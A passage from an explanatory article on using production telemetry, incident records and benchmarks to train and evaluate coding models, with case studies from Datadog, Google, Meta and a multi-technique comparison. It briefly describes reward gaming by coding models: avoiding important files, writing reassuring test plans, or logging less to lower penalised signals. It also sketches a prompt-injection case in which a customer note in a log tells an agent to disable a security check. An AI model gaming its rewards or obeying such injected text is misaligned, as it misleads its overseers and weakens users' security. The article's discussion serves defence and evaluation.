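The trace clearly helped only on BigCodeBench, which mostly tests practical use of software libraries. Fresh attempts did slightly better on LiveCodeBench's algorithm puzzles, though the difference could be due to chance. When given traces from every failing test, the model solved 261 of the BigCodeBench tasks, fewer than with a single trace.

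Adnan and Kuhn explain the possible benefit with information theory. If a fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit. The returned value contains at least as much information about the fault's location, L, as the test result does, and the full trace at least as much as the returned value:

I(L; test result) ≤ I(L; returned value) ≤ I(L; trace)

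If a program solves the wrong problem, its execution trace only shows each step working as written. This limits what a model could learn from traces, and the model may fail to use the information they do contain. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also found that traces weren't consistently more useful than plain error messages.

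It therefore seems best to give an agent a short extract from close to the failure and let it ask for more. None of these experiments tested recordings of customers' visits, which may well help an agent see where people get stuck. But there are practical obstacles to using them. LeadDev's *Observability tools weren’t built for AI debugging* (2026) points out that records of clicks and server errors usually sit in separate tools, often without a shared identifier.

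### DODO's benchmark from production

Runtime data can also help choose between code changes. An agent that optimises code against an artificial benchmark may speed up cases that customers rarely trigger. In *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks*, Ahmed and Bejda describe how Datadog, a monitoring company, tried to avoid this with a system called DODO.

DODO first uses two kinds of production data to build a benchmark for one function. A CPU profile shows how much of the function's time is spent in each function it calls. Samples of real calls show the inputs and the program's internal state, such as filter rules and caches.

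An agent writes a benchmark from the samples, runs it and compares its profile with the one from production. It then receives a list of the largest differences. If a function takes 12% of the time in production but 2% in the benchmark, the agent adds inputs that trigger that function. It stops when the profiles are at least 98% similar or it has used up its allotted turns. Both profiles must come from the same type of processor, because the relative speed of operations differs between types.

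DODO then freezes the benchmark, and a second agent tries to make the service's code faster. That agent can run the tests and the benchmark any number of times, and DODO keeps the fastest version. Because the agent can't edit the benchmark, it can't raise its score by making the benchmark easier.

Datadog tried this on eight functions in one of its largest services. The first two columns of figures below are Datadog's, and multiplying them gives the expected saving for the whole service:

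| Function | Share of the service's CPU | Reduction in the function's cost | Saving for the service | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intern | 9.8% | 40% | 3.9% | Caches tag IDs for each host |
| FilterPayloads | 2.7% | 75% | 2.0% | Looks up exact filters directly |
| NormalizeTags | 7.5% | 22% | 1.7% | Adds a fast path for plain text |
| writeTagsetsMut | 2.0% | 76% | 1.5% | Replaces a sort with a bitset |
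| filterTags | 1.1% | 82% | 0.9% | Rejects tags with a bitmask |
| ComputeTagsHash | 3.2% | 27% | 0.9% | Avoids a memory allocation |
| HandleFromSortedTags | 3.7% | 15% | 0.6% | Writes directly to a buffer |
| MergeTags | 11.5% | 4% | 0.5% | Sorts two halves separately |

An optimiser needs the profile because the saving from an improvement depends on how much processor time the function uses. MergeTags uses the most, but a 4% improvement saves only 11.5% × 4%, or about 0.5% of the service's total. FilterPayloads uses less than a quarter as much time, yet a 75% improvement saves 2.7% × 75%, or about 2%. The largest improvement, 82% in filterTags, saves less than 1%.

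NormalizeTags also shows why the inputs matter. In the samples, about 25% of tags contained capital letters, often from timestamps or version names, and the agent found a faster method suited to that mix. The mix can determine which method is faster. Suppose an old method takes 25 nanoseconds per tag, while a new one takes 10 for lower-case tags and 40 for the rest. The new method is faster if 25% of tags contain capitals, averaging 17.5 nanoseconds, but slower if 60% do, averaging 28.

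Datadog reports that three of the changes together saved more than 8% of the service's CPU, or on the order of 10,000 cores. The three largest savings in the table add up to only 7.6%, possibly because the changes also saved some work outside the functions themselves.

A saving measured in production is better evidence than a faster benchmark. But the account comes from Datadog, which built the system on two of its own products, and it doesn't compare DODO with the same agent using an artificial benchmark. Matching profiles show only that the code spends time in similar places. The benchmark can miss a rare input that the new code handles wrongly, so correctness depends on the tests.

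### ECO at Google

*ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger deployment, at Google. The company's profiler samples all of its running applications. ECO uses these samples to find functions that use a lot of compute, attributing time spent in shared libraries to the application code that called them. It then searches more than 10 million candidates for code that resembles inefficiencies engineers have fixed before, such as unnecessary data copies.

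A language model writes the change. ECO runs the tests, has the model review its own work and sends the change to the code's owners. After release, ECO uses the profiler again to measure how resource use changes as services adopt the new version.

Google has merged more than 6,400 of ECO's changes and rolled back fewer than 0.5%. They save the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. The low rollback rate partly reflects strict selection before release. For three common types of change, human reviewers rejected between 23% and 47% of the changes ECO produced, in addition to those that failed the automated checks.

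In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct ECO change with a different method. Production measurements showed that the reviewer's version greatly increased processor use, and Google had to revert it. A preference pair based on that review would have taught a model to prefer the slower code.

A trainer could use a frozen benchmark like DODO's as an efficiency reward for patches that pass the tests. This would be much faster than deploying every attempt, though neither company describes doing it. Google did fine-tune ECO's model on data that included about 55,000 past performance improvements. Engineers found these largely by searching commit messages and internal newsletters, so most of the labels came from what people wrote about the changes.

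### Labels from incidents

Companies already have some labels based on harm in production, because they investigate which changes cause outages. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used Meta's investigations to train models that predict whether a code change will cause a serious incident. Of 855,282 changes in the training period, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused one. These labels are more reliable than guesses based on later bug fixes, because experts had identified the cause of each incident.

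The best model, with 13 billion parameters, was tested on about 181,000 later changes and 305 incidents. The 10% of changes it scored as riskiest included 42.3% of those that caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for an older statistical model.

The risk score is useful for deciding which changes need extra care, but it would make a poor reward for a coding model. Of the roughly 18,100 changes scored as the riskiest 10%, about 129 caused an incident, so penalising them all would be wrong more than 99% of the time. A coding model might also lower the predicted risk of its changes by avoiding important files or writing a more reassuring test plan, since the test plan is one of the predictor's inputs.

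Meta uses the score to control releases. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score now helps decide which changes can skip human review. The automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and these caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The system selects low-risk changes, so the difference doesn't show that automated review is safer.

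Meta also uses incident records to evaluate the stored prompts that its editing agent follows for routine jobs. A prompt's changes can merge without human review only after the prompt has gone 60 days with no incidents and few reverts. This lets Meta learn from production results without retraining the model.

Other companies have similar records. Prime Video engineers must link each incident report to the commits responsible, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). The researchers started with 377 reports, and experts checked the links from 2024 by hand. About 5% of production commits led to a recorded incident, a far higher share than at Meta, perhaps partly because the companies define incidents differently. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company that traces some outages to individual changed lines.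 Labels that precise could suit methods such as Target-DPO, which penalises only the faulty lines.

All four studies concern predicting or managing risk. They don't show that training on incidents makes a model write safer code.

### Which of 40 changes caused the errors?

Suppose the online shop releases 40 changes at noon, and errors in the export rise sharply by one o'clock. If one change is responsible and the trainer labels all 40 as bad, 39 of the labels are wrong. All 40 could be wrong if the errors came instead from a supplier that started sending prices in a new format.

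Engineers can look for the change that caused the errors by undoing half of the changes, checking whether the errors stop, and repeating this with the remaining candidates. For 40 changes, this takes at most six rounds in total. A stack trace may shorten the search if only a few of the changes touched the code that failed.

A better method is to give each change its own switch and turn it on for a random half of the servers. Suppose the faulty change raises a server's error rate from 0.2% to 1.2%. For each of the other 39 changes, servers with and without the change both average about 0.7%, because about half the servers in each group also have the faulty change. Only the faulty change therefore shows a large difference between its two groups. The method works less well if changes depend on each other, or if an error appears only when two of them are present.

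Production data can also point to the wrong change even when the measurements are right. In the earlier example, the shop's 60-line patch copied a helper that couldn't read refunds in brackets, and a developer later repaired only the original. If a new change starts including refunds in exports, the errors begin with that change, and undoing it stops them. But the new code is fine, and the fault is in the copy merged months earlier. Incident reports often record the change that triggered a failure, which isn't always the one a coding model should learn to avoid.

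### What never reaches the logs

Telemetry covers only deployed code, so it contains no results for patches that reviewers rejected. Engineers also usually have to decide in advance what to record. Lightrun's *Why Observability Isn’t Enough for AI Coding Agents* gives the example of a trading system in which a flag had the wrong type, so large trades skipped a fraud check without causing an error. Lightrun sells a tool that captures values from a running program on request, which would help once somebody suspects a problem. Profilers also need less preparation than logs, and test runs can provide data on code that isn't deployed yet.

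Coding agents may widen the gaps. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests in 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents changed logging code less often than people did. When developers explicitly asked for logging, which was rare, agents ignored the request 67% of the time. If a trainer rewards a model for causing fewer logged errors, the model could also learn to write fewer log messages. A failure count taken outside the program, such as the web server's count of failed requests, would be harder to manipulate this way.

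Serious failures are also too rare to provide much training data. At Meta's rate of 0.23%, a team that merges 1,000 changes a year would get two or three examples. A small team would do better to turn each incident into a test, which can check thousands of attempts during training. Processor time and response time provide more data because every request produces a measurement.

Maintainability is harder to judge from telemetry and still needs a reviewer who knows the repository, because duplicated code, like that in the shop's 60-line patch, can run for months without causing an error. Optimising for production measurements may also make code harder to maintain. Datadog's improvement to FilterPayloads added a new type that appears in four files across two packages, and the post doesn't say whether the team finds the result harder to change.

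### Personal data and hostile log entries

The most useful runtime data is often the most private. To reproduce a crash, an agent may need the exact request that caused it, which could contain a customer's name, address or login token. LeadDev notes that companies often leave out the contents of requests for privacy and cost reasons, and remove sensitive headers for security. The missing data may include the detail that explains the failure.

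A developer who agrees to share coding sessions can't consent for the customers whose records appear in them. Training on a record is riskier than using it once as context, because the model may memorise it. Datadog avoided customer data by capturing calls only from internal copies of its service, which had similar data patterns.

Another option is to keep the pattern in the data and discard the content. In the NormalizeTags example, the important fact was that a quarter of tags had capital letters, not what any particular tag contained. The shop could replace every digit in a failed price with a 9, so "1.299,50" becomes "9.999,99". An agent could still reproduce the crash without learning what anyone paid. But automatic masking can miss private details, so a team should check a sample before giving the data to a model or an outside provider.

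Log text is also untrusted input, because outsiders can often influence it. A customer could enter a delivery note telling an AI agent to disable a security check, and the shop might copy that note into an error message. An agent that later reads the message while fixing the export could mistake the note for an instruction from its user. The CursorBench and DDBench examples show that agents have to deal with misleading evidence even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

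Telling the agent to treat logs only as evidence helps but is not a sufficient defence. An agent that reads production data should have read-only access and should not be able to release code by itself. The shop can also pass on only fixed fields, such as the error type, line number and masked price, and leave out free text unless the agent needs it. A trainer who uses production signals as training labels should check who can produce them, since an outsider could make a good change look bad by sending thousands of malformed requests.

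## Checking whether the training improved the code

A trained model usually does better on whatever its training rewarded, so a higher reward is weak evidence that the code improved. A trainer needs six further checks, and making them in order helps because failing an early one makes the later results hard to interpret.

### The checks in order

Trainers need to check correctness before quality, because a model's average quality score can improve when it solves fewer hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 easy tasks, averaging one style issue per solution, and 40 hard tasks, averaging four. Its overall average is 2.2 issues. After training, it solves the same easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones, and its code for those tasks is unchanged. If the 10 hard solutions still average four issues, the overall average falls by 35%, to 1.43, even though no solution has improved. A trainer can avoid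 this error by comparing quality only on tasks that both versions solve and reporting both pass rates.

The next step is to check the qualities that the training didn't target, which few of the studies in Kadam's review measured. A team that trains for readability should still run speed and security benchmarks, even if it expects no change.

The trainer then needs a measure that wasn't used in training, because code can satisfy one measure and still fail another. In one study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied the static analyser CodeQL. An independent measure can also be unreliable. One model judge's readability scores for Python had almost no correlation with people's (0.02), so it makes sense to compare a judge's scores with people's ratings on a sample before trusting it.

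The two versions also have to be compared at equal compute. A model that writes four drafts and keeps the best will often produce better code without any training, so both versions should get the same number of calls, and preferably the same number of tokens.

Any reported difference needs a margin of error. On a benchmark with 119 tasks, four changed outcomes move the score by 3.4 points. Training is also partly random, so a second run on the same data gives a slightly different model.

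The last check is to follow the code over time, as developers keep changing it.

### Ten techniques with equal budgets

Kadam's review, from October 2026, includes a large experiment that applies most of these checks. It compared ten techniques with a single answer from the same model:

- an instruction that names the quality to aim for
- planning the program's structure before writing it
- a loop that feeds static analysers' findings back to the model
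- having the model criticise and revise its own answer
- using the same model as a separate reviewer
- retrieving style-guide passages and examples of secure code
- best-of-n sampling
- SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

The four main models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters. Only the Gemma models were trained. Each technique had 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, including every turn by a critic or reviewer. Kadam ran each configuration three times, at a total cost of about $70,000.

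Best-of-n sampling, the baseline, generates n answers and keeps one. In this experiment, it discarded answers that failed the task's example tests, then picked the remaining answer with the fewest analyser findings, giving serious findings more weight. Techniques that need only one call per answer, including the trained models, also used their remaining calls for best-of-n.

With a single call, an instruction asking for quality added between 4.0 and 7.1 maintainability issues per thousand lines on every model, and the answers became 9 to 14% longer. With four calls, every technique produced fewer issues than a single answer did, but so did best-of-4. Kadam therefore also used four measures that the best-of-n ranking didn't optimise: the complexity of the code's logic, a model judge's score, BaxBench, and CWEval, which tests whether programs are both working and secure. Across these four measures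 and four models, best-of-4 matched or beat the instruction, planning, self-criticism, the reviewer and retrieval in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons for each technique.

By the analysers' own counts, the analyser loop's code had 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than best-of-4's. But the judge gave the loop's code lower scores for all four models. In human ratings, no technique differed clearly from best-of-4.

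Many techniques also seemed to make the code less correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and the larger Gemma solved about 96% of HumanEval+ problems with a single answer, and almost every technique lowered that figure, by up to 11 points. The analyser loop lowered it by 6.2 and 9.9 points for these two models, even though it kept a revision only if the example tests passed.

No technique scored clearly above or below a single answer on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which are too recent for any of the models to have trained on. The contest scores have a margin of error of about six points, which could hide a small loss but not one as large as the largest on HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ losses may have occurred because the models had memorised solutions, so that any departure from their first answer hurt, or because a score of 96% has more room to fall than to rise. On DeepSWE, a set of 113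 repository tasks released in July 2026, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly lost correctness, by 6.7 to 8.9 points with four of the techniques.

The experiment has its own weaknesses. Kadam scored maintainability on every answer, including those that didn't work, so the experiment doesn't fully pass the first check. Kadam matched the budgets by number of calls but not by number of tokens. The human raters were Kadam and colleagues from the same company, although they didn't know which technique had produced the code. Most tasks involve one Python function, so they don't test whether a model reuses existing code.

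### What training added

The training used the same kind of signal as the best-of-n ranking. SFT learned from solutions that passed the tests and had no analyser findings, and DPO learned from pairs of passing solutions, preferring the one with fewer findings. Reinforcement learning rewarded solutions that passed the tests with no findings. The table shows maintainability issues per thousand lines:

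| Training | Gemma 31B, one call | Gemma 31B, best-of-4 | Gemma 26B, one call | Gemma 26B, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 19.2 | 28.9 | 20.7 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 16.7 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
| DPO | 20.6 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 12.9 | 20.2 | 14.0 |

Training and sampling each helped, and combining them helped more, but almost all the gains were in the analysers' counts. In 24 comparisons with the untrained model's best-of-4 (three kinds of training, two models and four independent measures), the trained models did clearly better in two and clearly worse in one.

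Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on the larger Gemma. Each technique used its published settings and at most 16 calls, while best-of-n used about four. The main measures were Pylint's score for readability, an instruction-count score for efficiency and CWEval for security. On the quality each technique was meant to improve, only CodeChain clearly beat best-of-n, while 22 techniques did clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two clear wins. CodeChain revises its own answers and involves no training. The readability comparison slightly favours best-of-n, which also used Pylint to rank answers.

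Ten of the 66 train the model that writes the code: SVEN, SafeCoder, SFT + DPO, CodeDPO, MPCoder, Afterburner, PurpCode, SecCoderX, SmellCC and REAL. Some of the others train only a helper, such as a scorer that chooses among answers. Seven of the ten beat a single answer from the untrained model on every measure of their target, but none did so against best-of-n with about four calls. That comparison is uneven because nine of the ten used only about one call per task. Three of them beat best-of-2.

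The count of wins leaves out how many calls each method needs. With one call, 57.0% of SecCoderX's programs were both working and secure, compared with 47.9% for the untrained model. Best-of-n reached about the same rate, 57.1%, but needed four times as many calls.

CodeDPO, which trains a model on preference pairs, gives only weak evidence of more efficient code. The trained model's programs ran in a quarter less time than the untrained model's, but their instruction-count score didn't improve, and timing is the noisier measure.

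These results show that a team should try sampling with the same signal before crediting a gain to training. They don't rule out that preference training can improve code, because the main experiment used an analyser rather than a maintainer to choose the preferred code in each DPO pair, and it trained only small add-ons to two mid-sized models.

### Why best-of-n is hard to beat, and when training pays

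Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a task follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 4 answers is then 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. Training would have to raise the average quality by about one standard deviation to match best-of-4. In practice the ranking is imperfect, and the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the ranking's scores and true quality. With a correlation of 0.5, best-of-4 gains about 0.5 standard deviations.

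When the ranking is imperfect, choosing from more answers can also produce more wrong picks. On the larger Gemma, best-of-n passed 94.0% of HumanEval+ with 4 calls and 90.9% with 16, while a single answer passed 96.1%. Kadam suspects that a larger pool is more likely to contain a minimal program that passes the example tests but fails the hidden ones.

Sampling also can't select an answer that the model never writes. If 20% of the model's patches call the shop's helper, a set of four patches will include at least one that does 59% of the time. If only 2% call it, that chance falls to 8%. Training can raise that 2%, so it is most useful for good practices that the model rarely follows.

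The other argument for training is cost. The trainer pays for it once, whereas best-of-4 needs three extra calls on every task. After reinforcement learning, the smaller Gemma had about as few maintainability issues with one call as the untrained model had with best-of-4, and it passed more of HumanEval+ (95.3%, compared with 86.4%). Kadam's six training runs on the Gemma models cost an average of $372 each. In the comparison of 66 techniques, a call cost about 0.034 cents. At those prices, training pays for itself after roughly 370,000 tasks. A busy completion service could handle that many in minutes, while a small team with its own model might take years. The saving isn't guaranteed, because training can also make the code less correct. With one call, the larger Gemma came close to best-of-4 on maintainability after DPO, but its HumanEval+ score fell to 80.4%.

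### Code that has to be extended

Nearly all of these measurements cover only the model's first solution. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to keep building on their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, split into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent has to design the structure itself. It never sees the tests.

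In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, more complex patterns, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program has to rewrite much of it twice.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function gets a mass:

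mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the shop's export feature has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each. The first function has a mass of 160 and the other four have a mass of 20 each, or 80 together, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%.

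None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and both measures grew at least five times as fast.

Telling the agents to write good code cut initial verbosity by up to about a third, and initial erosion by even more in the best case. But the code then decayed at the same average rate as without those instructions, about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, if better instructions lower the starting level by 13 points, the code returns to the old starting level after ten checkpoints. The instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

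Newer models write code that is less eroded. In Kadam's October runs on the same benchmark, erosion was 0.33 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.35 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The lowest erosion in the original study was 0.49, for GPT-5.5. The two sets of runs may have used different set-ups. Kadam also reports only the level of erosion, not its growth from one checkpoint to the next, so the newer models' code may start out less eroded but erode at the same rate.

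Orlanski and colleagues tested instructions, not training, so preference training might still slow the decay. A trainer could check by running the old and new models through the same series of changes and comparing how fast the code decays as well as how good it is at the start. For the shop, a useful series would be to fix the comma bug, then add refunds in brackets, then add a second currency.

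### Reading an A/B test

Suppose that, in an A/B test of a coding agent, 80% of the old model's edits persist and 81.6% of the new model's do. That is a relative increase of 2%, about the size of the change that Cursor reported for Composer.

A test needs about 9,500 edits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the edits are independent, but one developer's edits tend to resemble each other. With 50 edits per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs 5.9 times as many, or about 56,000 edits from 1,100 developers. A team that ignores the correlation may mistake the habits of a few heavy users for an effect of the model.

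Results also depend on which users are studied. Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to JetBrains' sessions and to three public collections, and found clear differences in what developers asked for and in what order. A result from one product may therefore not hold in another, or even for everyone using the same product. For example, if persistence rises by 2.5 points in small projects, which account for 90% of the edits, and falls by 6.5 points in large ones, it still rises by 1.6 points overall.

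When comparing models on maintainability, assigning whole teams or repositories to each model is better than assigning individual developers. If two colleagues use different models in the same codebase, one may spend time repairing code that the other's model wrote, and that time then counts against the wrong model.

The test also has to run for months to catch faults like the copied helper. A company can keep a small group on the old model for that long, even while everyone else gets frequent updates. Frequent updates also lead to more false positives. If a team tests 100 useless updates at the 5% level, two or three will look like significant improvements.

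If persistence rises by 2% in a well-run test, the new version caused slightly more edits to survive among the test's users during that period. The edits weren't necessarily better, because faster answers, fewer risky edits or less noticeable faults could also raise persistence. The team should therefore decide before the test which other measures to report, including the number of edits, response times and reverts.

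A blind review can help show whether the training improved the code. The team could take 200 random edits from each group, including deleted ones, and ask maintainers to look for faults without knowing which model wrote each edit. If the share of edits with copied code fell from 20% to 10%, the margin of error on that 10-point drop would be about seven points, so the drop would be detectable.

### The checklist applied to one claim

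Kadam reports that after reinforcement learning, the larger Gemma's code had 13.6 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the untrained model's code from a single answer, a reduction of about half. The table instead compares the two models when both use best-of-4.

| Check | Untrained | Trained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code still correct? | 94.0% on HumanEval+, 29.1% on new contests | 88.3% and 28.1% | Worse on HumanEval+, no clear change on new contests |
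| Did other qualities hold up? | Efficiency score of 80.8, 55.4% working and secure | 78.9 and 56.2% | No clear change |
| Does an independent measure agree? | Judge's score of 4.48 out of 5 | 4.51 | No clear improvement |
| Does the gain survive equal compute? | 19.2 issues | 12.9 issues | Yes, but it is a third, not half |
| Is the gain larger than the noise? | – | 6.3 fewer issues, with a margin of 2.2 | Yes |
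| Does it last as the code grows? | – | – | Not tested |

The training did reduce the issues that its reward counted, but the other measures give no sign that the code became easier to maintain.
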